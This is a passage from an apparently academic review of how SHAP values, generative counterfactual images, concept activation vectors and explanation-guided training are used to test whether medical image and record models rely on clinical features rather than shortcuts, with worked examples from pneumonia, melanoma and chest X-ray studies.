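Someone who wants to know whether a model decides as a clinician does should use interventional values, despite their flaws, because conditional values can produce a match with clinical features that comes entirely from correlations in the data. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* instead recommends conditional approximations, where feasible, when clinical variables are correlated. Its other suggestion, to group correlated variables, is safer. In the example, antibiotics and fever as a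 group get 0.5 with either kind of value, and the reader can see that the attribution doesn't separate them.

### What SHAP values leave out

Even a perfect interventional value cannot show whether a cue still predicts the disease, because the software computes it from the model and the patients' variables without using their diagnoses. In a linear model, a variable's interventional value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's measurement and the average. If the variable stops predicting the disease at a new hospital, the coefficient stays the same.

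*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* overlooks this when it applies SHAP to patients from other hospitals to assess whether the model's "reasoning transferred". A similar feature ranking there would mean only that the same model had done the same arithmetic on similar patients. The model's accuracy at those hospitals shows whether its cues still predict referral.

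Other studies of patient records are more careful. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* warns that its top-ranked variables may be markers of severe disease or complex treatment. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* states that its SHAP values describe the model, not the causes of sepsis. These warnings are about how the variables relate to the disease, so a reader could still assume that the ranking correctly shows which variables the model used. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, on calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, adds that information shared among correlated variables may have influenced the values for individual variables.

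The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* is less cautious. It describes a model whose top-ranked variables were serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function), the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and age, "in line with known clinical risk factors". It then says that a cardiologist could map a typical SHAP plot directly to clinical logic. But age is related to most diseases and treatment decisions, so many models that use it for quite different purposes would produce a similar list. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that a high SHAP value may point to an unmeasured proxy.

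A good model can also need a variable that has no link to the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Two patients both have a glucose level of 140. For one who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes works out at about 2%. For one who ate 20 units, it is over 99.9%. Breakfast doesn't cause diabetes, result from it or correlate with it, but a doctor would certainly ask about it. An agreement score based on a list of diabetes signs would count a large attribution for breakfast as a mismatch.

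Martin and Haufe worry that people will misread such attributions. High carbohydrate intake gets a negative value, which could suggest that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Their method uses a causal diagram to remove this effect, and it gives breakfast an importance of zero. Zero is a good description of how breakfast relates to diabetes, but an accurate model does use breakfast, so zero is wrong as a measure of what the model uses.

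The same confusion could make some proposed fixes harmful. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates causal relationships from the data and uses them to lower the attributions of features merely correlated with the target. If a model depends on a chest drain, lowering the drain's attribution would hide that dependence and make the explanation look more clinical.

### The model that learned asthma was good for you

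The best-known correlated cue in medical AI was noticed because it contradicted what doctors believed. Caruana and colleagues describe a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

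The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor. According to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they decided that the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In later lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

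A correct prediction could have killed people, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose pneumonia kills 5% of asthmatics in intensive care, 20% of asthmatics treated at home, and 11% of other patients. A model trained on hospital records learns the 5%, and tests on more records from the same hospitals confirm it. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions would send asthmatics home, where their risk is 20%. The model correctly predicts who dies under existing care, but admission decisions depend on who would die without admission. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) makes the related point that explanations of models that predict outcomes answer a prognostic question about what drives the predicted risk.

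A simple measure of agreement could have missed this. A ranking of variables by the size of their attributions might have included asthma, which doctors would have recognised as important, but they disagreed with the model about whether it raised or lowered risk. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' survey model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist unexpectedly lowered the predicted risk of death. A list of the model's variables would look sensible to a doctor who couldn't see which way each one moved the prediction.

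The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler and more readable model. On one of the project's datasets, logistic regression had an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and anyone could inspect its curves. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive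 care explains these effects too, but they did not confirm it.

The direction of an effect is harder to see in less transparent models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which a SHAP plot for age misrepresents how the prediction changes when only age changes, because other variables, such as chest pain during exercise, depend on age. For models that add up one curve per variable, the plot shows this change exactly.

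An expert can repair the pneumonia model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it still leaves asthmatics' predicted risk too low, because asthma then adds nothing to their score. Clinicians have to use their own knowledge to decide how far to raise the risk, because the data can't show it. Asthmatics rarely went without the extra care, and Caruana notes in his slides that withholding it to find out would be unethical.

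### When a correlated cue is good enough

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% chance, mainly because that patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year. Past admissions mostly reflect illness and don't cause the next one. A hospital can still sensibly use them to decide whom to telephone after discharge, but it shouldn't conclude that refusing to admit patients would make them healthier.

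There is also evidence that discarding such cues reduces accuracy. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models that used only variables that influence the outcome with models that used every available variable. On all 16 prediction tasks, which covered health, employment, education and other areas, the models with every variable were more accurate, both on the kind of data they were trained on and in new settings. They also lost no more accuracy than the other models when moved to a new setting.

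*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the causal variables in these tasks had an unstable relationship with the outcome, while some of the non-causal ones had a stable relationship with it. On that reading, the experiment shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these datasets. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example of the opposite result, in which a model without causal constraints made smaller errors on familiar data but larger ones when the correlations between variables changed.

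Nastl and Hardt's result is good evidence against restricting a model to causes of the outcome, but it gives little support to a model that uses chest drains. In diagnosis, that restriction would exclude the dark gap and the drain, since both are effects of the disease. A model given all the variables could do better because of stable signs like the gap. Tests in new settings also can't reproduce the effects of hospitals acting on a model's output, which was the danger with asthma.

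A correlated cue is acceptable if the correlation holds where the hospital will use the model, and if acting on the model's output doesn't destroy that correlation. Chest drains fail the first condition when the model is meant to find untreated patients. Asthma fails the second when the model is used to decide who gets intensive care. Past admissions probably meet both when the output only prompts a telephone call. A developer can check the first condition by testing the model on patients from the new hospital, at the point in their care when doctors would use it. Checking the second requires knowing how treatment affected the data, which the researchers on the pneumonia project learned by asking its doctors.

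## What happens when the clinical feature itself is changed?

A model can stay accurate at a new hospital without using the findings that doctors there rely on. To test whether it uses a particular finding, researchers can change only that finding, as they did with the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. If lightening a mole lowers the melanoma score and nothing else in the photograph has changed, the model uses the mole's darkness.

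Clinical findings are harder to change in an image than side markers or surgical ink because they are part of the tissue. For example, dermatologists look for an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines that can be a sign of melanoma. A simple filter can't remove the mesh without also changing the lesion's colour, so researchers use generative models, which learn from thousands of real images what such images look like. The result is a counterfactual image, an altered copy that shows what change would affect the diagnostic model's output.

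### How a generative model edits an image

Many recent studies use diffusion models. During training, software adds noise to real images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo each step. The trained network can turn pure noise into a new image. To edit an existing image, the software adds only enough noise to hide the details, then steers the denoising towards the desired change. The layout stays the same, but the details can change.

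The classifier under study can guide how an image is changed. At each step, the software computes which small change would raise the classifier's score for a diagnosis such as melanoma, and makes that change. A person then compares the result with the original, which can reveal cues that nobody suspected.

Alternatively, the researcher names a finding, has the generator add it, and only then runs the classifier. This measures how the classifier responds to that finding, but it can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to name.

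### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers on the task of separating melanomas from harmless lookalikes. DeGrave also led the study of COVID-19 shortcuts, but this time the classifiers guided the image edits. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm was an academic model whose later version is approved for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

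The team used 20,260 images from ISIC, taken through a magnifying skin scope, and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. They trained one generator for each combination of classifier and collection, ten in all. Each generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator alters images while a second network tries to tell altered images from real ones. The generator received an image and a target score. Training rewarded it for producing a realistic image that got the target score from the classifier and that the generator could turn back into the original.

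An earlier version of this technique compared each altered image only with real images that the classifier had given the same score. If photographs with high melanoma scores often happened to contain a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers even if they didn't affect the classifier's score. To prevent this, DeGrave and colleagues compared altered images with real images of every score. But they also cut the weight on recovering the original image from 100 to 3, because the differences had to be large enough for people to see. The lower weight allows more changes that don't affect the classifier's score.

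For each photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. After the team discarded images with visible flaws, 192 photographs remained, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two dermatologists judged the pairs without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant. They said which version looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed, at first in their own words and later partly by choosing from a list built from those words.

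Darker lesion pigmentation was the most common difference between paired images for every classifier in both collections, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, which is consistent with dermatologists treating darker pigmentation as a sign of malignancy. The exception was ModelDerm on skin-scope images, which it had not been trained on. Three of the classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks.

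The dermatologists also noticed many differences outside the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin usually went with a benign answer in skin-scope images, and prominent skin grooves did so for Scanoma and ModelDerm. A pinker image pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference overall, and it consistently went with "malignant". This difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generators may not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit can't show which of the two the classifiers respond to.

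DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of pinkness without a generator, because software can shift an image's colour precisely. They recoloured all 20,260 ISIC images. DeepDerm scored the pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The team could not test lesion pigmentation or pigment networks this way, so those findings rest on the generated images and on what two people could see in them. The number of image pairs in which those two people noticed a difference also doesn't show how much that difference changed the score, since a faint change can have a large effect.

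### Using the right feature and deciding by another

The audit is evidence that the classifiers partly agree with dermatologists. All five used lesion pigmentation, but it may not have determined every diagnosis.

Suppose a model gives a lesion 2 points for dark pigmentation and 1 point if the surrounding skin lacks grooves, and reports melanoma when the total is above 2.5. Pigmentation has the larger effect, and the model never flags a pale lesion. Among dark lesions, though, the result depends entirely on the surrounding skin. A dermatologist who knew only that the model relied mainly on pigmentation would have accurate information but couldn't explain why it flagged one dark lesion and not another.

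Two of Scanoma's false alarms differ in this way. In one, a benign lesion had dark pigmentation and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. In the other, dark pigmentation contributed, but so did the lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm missed a melanoma. Its counterfactual image suggests that it might have caught the melanoma if the lesion had been paler and redder and the skin less hairy, but a dermatologist would not usually treat dark pigmentation as evidence against melanoma.

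In both collections, Scanoma's answers also matched the dermatologists' most closely on which version in each pair looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

### Whose features do the images show?

Using a generator to explain a classifier means using one neural network to explain another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this makes it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator's biases.

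Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a diffusion model to add signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, to photographs of healthy eyes and to remove them from photographs of diseased ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated photograph from sets of three, and were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Five ophthalmologists then graded real and generated photographs for the disease, and were right on 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. This second test used only 20 photographs of each kind, and the team had picked generated photographs that most participants had already taken for real.

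However, when the ordinary classifier alone steered the diffusion model, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. The team needed a second classifier, trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. This robust classifier produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. The final method used the robust classifier's directions, adjusted to stay close to those of the ordinary classifier.

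The ordinary classifier did change its answer on the final images, so visible lesions, together with whatever else changed, are enough to alter its output. The lesions' realistic appearance is weaker evidence that the ordinary classifier relies on them, because the diffusion model and the robust classifier produced that appearance.

A feature's absence from the edits is also hard to interpret. In OCT scans, the method filled in the cavities left by disease but often didn't restore the retina's normal thickness, which clinicians check. Ilanchezian and colleagues say the classifier may not have used thickness, or the diffusion model may have been bad at changing it.

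Kelly and colleagues avoid this problem by not using a generator. For a brain scan that a classifier labels healthy, their software finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as a tumour. It then uses a tool called ReX to find a minimal set of pixels in the tumour scan that is enough to produce the tumour label. Next, it picks a small patch of the healthy scan and shifts its pixels step by step towards the values in that set until the label changes. If this fails, the software tries a larger patch.

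The method changed the classifier's answer on 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin lesion images while keeping the altered images close to the originals. A GAN trained on the same data also changed most answers, but its outputs resembled one another far more than the original images did. It had apparently learned one standard alteration and applied it to nearly every image, so its outputs would explain more about the GAN than about the classifier.

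Without a generator, the altered patch may not look like a real tumour, and Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need it to. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out how small a change can alter the model's answer, but less useful for testing whether the model uses a clinical finding. A grey smudge that triggers "tumour" doesn't show how the model responds to real tumours. ReX also finds its pixels by covering parts of the image, usually with black, so the objections to occlusion apply here too. Clinicians have yet to test whether the images help them.

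### Adding one disease to a chest X-ray

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) chose the finding before editing the image. Their tool, *RoentMod*, combines two existing diffusion systems to edit a chest X-ray according to a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". They added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how four existing models' predictions changed for that disease and for five others.

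A radiologist and a radiology resident read 800 edited X-rays without seeing the prompts. They judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding was present in 89–99% of the edits. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70% of the edits that requested them.

Adding one disease raised the predictions for others in all four models. Even in Ark+, the model with the fewest such effects, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use any disease as a shortcut for predicting the rest, as if they had learned to recognise sick patients in general.

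That may well be true, but some of the rise could have other causes. The readers found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of edits meant to add something else, and in 92% of those meant to add edema (fluid in the lungs). A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images was right. The team also accepts that the edits may contain changes that no reader can see. Passing a normal X-ray through the generator without adding a disease would help measure their effect.

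A percentile ranks an X-ray's hernia score against those of other X-rays and isn't the probability of a hernia. If 2% of patients have a hernia, a sensible cut-off lies near the 98th percentile. A shift from the 20th percentile to the 60th shows that the score responds to something other than a hernia, but the X-ray stays well below the cut-off, so the diagnosis wouldn't change.

The team then trained a new model on real X-rays together with edited copies. Most of the unwanted responses disappeared, and the area under the ROC curve for edema rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on X-rays from the same source and from 0.70 to 0.76 on those from another hospital. But the new model tended to underpredict a disease when another was present, because each edited image contained exactly one added disease.

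### Testing an audit on classifiers with known targets

Researchers can check such an audit by running it on positive controls. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) did this for skin cancer. Its diffusion model has seven settings, one for each finding on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. Raising a setting from 0 to 1 is meant to add that finding while the other six settings stay fixed. The team measured how much this changed the classifier's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 2.7.

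Before the first run, the researchers wrote down a pass rule for two control classifiers, one trained to recognise pigmentation and the other to recognise blue-whitish veil, a hazy film over part of a lesion. For each classifier, the knob for its feature had to produce the largest significant rise in at least three of four kinds of starting image. The pigmentation control passed in all four, but the veil control failed in all four, so the audit wasn't valid by the researchers' own rule.

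The fault was mainly in the control, a classifier that the team had trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. These labels came from a concept bottleneck model, a network that scores named findings before it gives a diagnosis. Veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had a label of 0.5 or more. The two quarters therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and 1.12 in pigment network. Training on them gave the classifier little information about veil, and it responded much more strongly to the knobs for vessels and pigmentation.

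For the next attempt, the team paired images that had the same diagnosis and similar labels for six findings but differed in the seventh. They made four controls for each of the four findings whose knobs worked best: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression (scar-like areas where part of the lesion has faded). All 16 controls passed.

The labels for these controls came from the same network that had labelled the generator's training images, so a shared error could have produced the match. Rahman and colleagues therefore relabelled the images with a second network and trained new controls. All 12 new controls passed, but they covered only three findings. The team left out regression because it yielded 37 training pairs, fewer than the 50 their rule required.

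These results are good evidence that the audit can find what a classifier was trained to detect, but the counts of 16 and 12 overstate the strength of that evidence. The four controls for each finding share the same image pairs, so there are only four and three independent tests. Both labelling networks also learned from the same expert-labelled images. The team chose the matched design after seeing the first design fail, although they set each new rule before the run that tested it.

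### Concept activation vectors on the same classifiers

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an older way to test for a named finding, uses the network's internal activity instead of edited images. It records this activity, a long list of numbers, for images that show the finding and for random images. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups, which gives a direction from the random images towards those that show the finding. This direction is the concept activation vector.

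The software then checks, for each test image, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's melanoma score. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and the direction for veil is (0.8, 0.6). If the melanoma score for one image rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second, a step in the veil direction raises the score by 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 per unit, and the image counts as positive. If 70 of 100 images are positive, the TCAV score is 0.7.

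Rahman and colleagues' version of TCAV identified the targets of 11 of the 16 matched controls, while the image edits identified all 16. A version from Captum, a standard software library, identified none of the three it was tried on. TCAV also passed the faulty veil control that the edits had rejected, because its example images for veil came from the same labels as the control and so contained the same mixture of veil, vessels and pigment network.

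Rahman and colleagues partly attribute the weak results to a technical limitation. In some networks, only an average and a weighted sum follow the last layers, so a given step in the concept's direction has the same effect on every image. The TCAV score, which is the share of images that count as positive, can then only be 0 or 1. This explanation applies to convolutional networks, but four of the five failures were on vision transformers. The comparison tests only two implementations of TCAV, and other versions may do better.

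A third method, a regression, did as well as the edits on the controls. The team used the seven findings and the image's colour to predict each classifier's output on real images, and the target finding had the largest coefficient for all 16 controls. This test was easy because matching had removed most of the correlation between findings, which is what usually misleads a regression. On ordinary melanoma classifiers, where the findings occur together, the regression gave blood vessels the largest coefficient and regression structures a negative one. When the team edited the findings instead, these classifiers barely responded to vessels and had a large positive response to regression structures.

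### Responses from classifiers trained on shuffled labels

The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which left no real link between image and diagnosis to learn. These classifiers therefore shouldn't appear to rely on clinical findings in an audit, yet 13% of the tests on them showed a significant positive response to a knob. Eleven of the 18 responded most to pigmentation, and four of them would have passed the rule for controls as pigmentation detectors.

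Almost any function of an image changes somewhat when the image gets darker. With 64 generated sequences per test, even a tiny change is statistically significant if it is consistent. A significant result therefore shows that the classifier's output changes with the edit. Like a matching heatmap, this can occur in a network that has learned nothing about the disease.

It is better to compare the sizes of the responses. Rahman and colleagues divided each response by the spread of the classifier's logits on real images and compared the result with the results for the shuffled-label classifiers. The table shows average responses for six classifiers trained on the ISIC 2020 and six on the HAM10000 collection. The last two columns show the ISIC classifiers' scaled response and the value that 95% of shuffled-label classifiers fell below.

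| Finding added | Change in logit, ISIC 2020 | Change in logit, HAM10000 | Scaled response, ISIC 2020 | 95% level, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | +4.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Regression | +2.17 | +0.53 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Blood vessels | +0.29 | −1.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The pigmentation result is the most secure. It appeared in all six HAM10000 classifiers and, after the team trained nine more ISIC classifiers, in all 15 of those. Across the 15, the log-odds of melanoma rose by an average of 3.12, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 23. The scaled response of 1.01 was about four times the shuffled-label average of 0.23, but it wasn't far above the shuffled-label 95% level of 0.88, so the most responsive shuffled-label classifiers came fairly close to the real ones. That 95% level is a rough estimate because it comes from only 18 classifiers.

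The response to regression structures did not carry over to HAM10000. The controls for this response were also weak, because the regression knob moved them barely more than another knob did.

This supports the 2023 audit's finding that skin-cancer classifiers use pigmentation, but they may not weigh it as dermatologists do. The checklist counts an atypical pigment network as a major criterion and irregular pigmentation as a minor one, yet the ISIC classifiers responded strongly to the pigmentation knob and hardly at all to the network knob (+0.05). Rahman and colleagues leave this contrast for further study because no dermatologist has checked whether the generated images show the atypical forms the checklist describes.

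### When one knob changes several findings

All of these tests assume that an edit changes only one finding, but the knobs changed more than one. The second labelling network scored the generated images for all seven findings. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the scores for pigmentation and streaks by 3.2 standard deviations each, and the score for veil by 7.2. Veil scores may vary little among real images, which would inflate the last figure. Even so, a classifier that used only veil could respond to the pigmentation knob.

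After the main analysis, the team estimated how much of each classifier's response went with each measured change in the images. Veil accounted for only 3–18% of the response to the pigmentation knob. In the 31 generated sequences where pigmentation rose more than any other finding, the melanoma score still went up in all six ISIC classifiers. So veil probably isn't the main cause. But the measured changes explained only 10–29% of the variation in the responses, so something nobody measured could explain much of the rest.

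Part of the effect came from colour, since changing only the overall colour of a generated image moved the logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. The generator also had its own colour bias. Before the team corrected it, about 80% of the images in one test had colours outside the range that covers nearly all real images.

The generated images also lacked something that the classifiers use. The six ISIC classifiers separated real melanomas from benign lesions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 to 0.91, but on generated cases the melanoma classifiers reached only 0.63 to 0.68. The images were only 128 pixels wide, so they may lack fine detail.

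Unwanted changes to an image can hide a classifier's response to a feature as well as create one. When the generator added blood vessels, it also weakened other findings, including the pigment network, and the ISIC classifiers' scores rose by only 0.29. The team estimated that the vessels themselves raised the scores by 0.40 to 1.25 and the other changes lowered them by 0.12 to 0.77. Concluding from the small rise that these classifiers ignore blood vessels would probably have been wrong, even though the audit had passed all its matched controls for vessels.

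## Does it help to train or build a model to agree with clinicians?

Developers can train a model until its heatmaps match experts' outlines, or build it so that it must score clinical findings before giving a diagnosis. If either approach fully worked, the model would have little besides the clinical features to rely on, and most doubts about what a match proves would disappear.

### Penalising attributions in the wrong place

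Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which normally measures prediction error. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for attributions in the wrong place. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, their loss is

loss = prediction error + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢgᵢ)²

Here gᵢ is the gradient, with respect to pixel i, of the log probabilities summed over the classes. Aᵢ is 1 if an expert has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The loss has no term that rewards large gradients on relevant pixels, because those gradients should often be small when the model is already confident.

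Developers usually choose settings like λ by accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, a model that uses it will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two terms are about the same size.

They tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of grey indicated the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares. This improvement is good evidence, independent of any heatmap, that the network stopped relying on the squares.

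Training medical models to agree with clinicians usually involves comparing Grad-CAM heatmaps with experts' outlines of abnormalities. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) compares each abnormality's heatmap only with the outline of that abnormality, so that on an X-ray with several findings, a heatmap for one isn't rewarded for highlighting another. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* reports better agreement on chest X-rays at comparable accuracy, and refers to the "spatial faithfulness" of its explanations. But the training rewarded agreement, so a higher agreement score shows only that the training worked as intended.

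### Changing the heatmap but keeping the shortcut

Ross and colleagues start from the premise that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour. If the explanations are only partly faithful, a model can lower the penalty while still using the shortcut.

Suppose a melanoma classifier depends only on surgical ink, where m is 0 for no ink and 1 for full ink:

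probability of melanoma = 0.1 + 0.8 × (3m² − 2m³)

The probability rises from 10% without ink to 90% with full ink. Its slope is 4.8m(1 − m), where m is the amount of ink from 0 to 1, so the slope is zero at both ends. If every training image has either no ink or full ink, the gradient on the ink and the penalty are always zero. A gradient heatmap would not highlight the ink, although removing the ink would reverse the answer.

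In a deep network, each cell of the Grad-CAM grid depends on an area of the image much larger than the cell, so the cell over a mole can respond to ink beside the mole. Training could therefore move the heatmap's red area onto the mole while the ink still determined the model's answer.

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) retrained image networks to give misleading heatmaps while keeping their accuracy. Stable accuracy doesn't prove that a network still relies on the same parts of the image, an objection the paper discusses. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes earlier work that altered heatmaps without retraining, using changes to the image that were too small to see and didn't affect the predicted label.

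Training a model to agree with clinicians can make its explanations match the clinical feature more often, whether or not the model uses that feature. If the match rate rose to 95% in both cases, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a match would be no evidence that the model uses the feature. The training may still have improved the model, but finding out requires an intervention or test data in which the shortcut no longer works.

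### Whether the training removes shortcuts

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on chest X-rays. They expected that better heatmaps would come with better performance on new data.

In one experiment, networks learned to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish collection and 10% from an American one, and the test data reversed these proportions. A network that had learned to recognise the source would therefore do badly on the test. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differ. In the other experiment, networks learned to detect pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, and the masks were boxes around the pneumonia.

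The team compared several kinds of training. GradMask, like the original gradient penalty, penalises gradients outside the mask, but it uses the gradients of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff instead runs the network on the image and on a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises any difference in the network's internal activity between the two. As a control, the team also trained networks only on the shuffled copies. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the test data, and the overlap (IoU) between the mask and the strongest Integrated Gradients attributions, averaged over ten runs.

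| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

On pneumonia, the ordinary network did far worse than guessing because the shortcut's link to the diagnosis was reversed in the test data. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 of an ordinary network trained and tested on data without the shortcut. But its heatmaps overlapped less with the boxes, so a developer choosing by heatmap would have rejected the best model. GradMask tied for the highest overlap but did no better than guessing, though this was still a large improvement on 0.20.

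Viviano and colleagues report no relationship in the real data between better attributions and better performance on new data. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large. The pneumonia overlaps are also so low that differences between them mean little. On the enlarged-heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both measures, though the gains in AUC were about as large as the variation between runs.

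ActDiff may have done well on pneumonia because it directly penalises the network's dependence on the background. In the ink example, shuffling the background would destroy the ink and change the network's activity, so the network would be penalised even if its slope were flat. But ActDiff can't remove a shortcut inside the mask, and it can worsen performance. When the data contained no link between source and disease, it lowered the AUC for an enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63.

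The brain MRI study *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* also found better agreement without a clear gain in faithfulness. It trained networks to tell three types of tumour apart, using an extra loss term that rewarded heatmaps for moving with the image when it was flipped or cropped. Although this term used no tumour outlines, the heatmap's peak landed on the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%, and the share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Results on faithfulness tests were mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 with and without the extra term. The study used one dataset and one random seed, so these differences could be noise.

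The same study cites earlier work showing that information outside the tumour can predict the tumour type in this dataset. Both kinds of network identified about 94–95% of pituitary tumours correctly, though their heatmaps peaked on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. If the networks were using that outside information, the heatmaps correctly showed what they relied on, and training the heatmaps to peak on the tumour could make them less accurate.

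Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are too unreliable to be a good training target, and propose an objective that also makes the explanations robust. Across their experiments, it reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. Training with expert annotations can therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts, but the evidence for this comes from errors on test data.

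### Models that predict clinical findings first

In a concept bottleneck model, an image network scores each clinical concept on a list, such as an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil. A second model, often a simple one, computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Concept activation vectors, by contrast, are used to look for a concept in a network that has already been trained.

This lets a clinician correct the model. Suppose the model reports melanoma whenever it finds at least two of the listed concepts, and it has found only an atypical network and a veil. A dermatologist who sees that the "veil" is glare from the skin scope can set the veil to "absent", and the diagnosis changes to benign.

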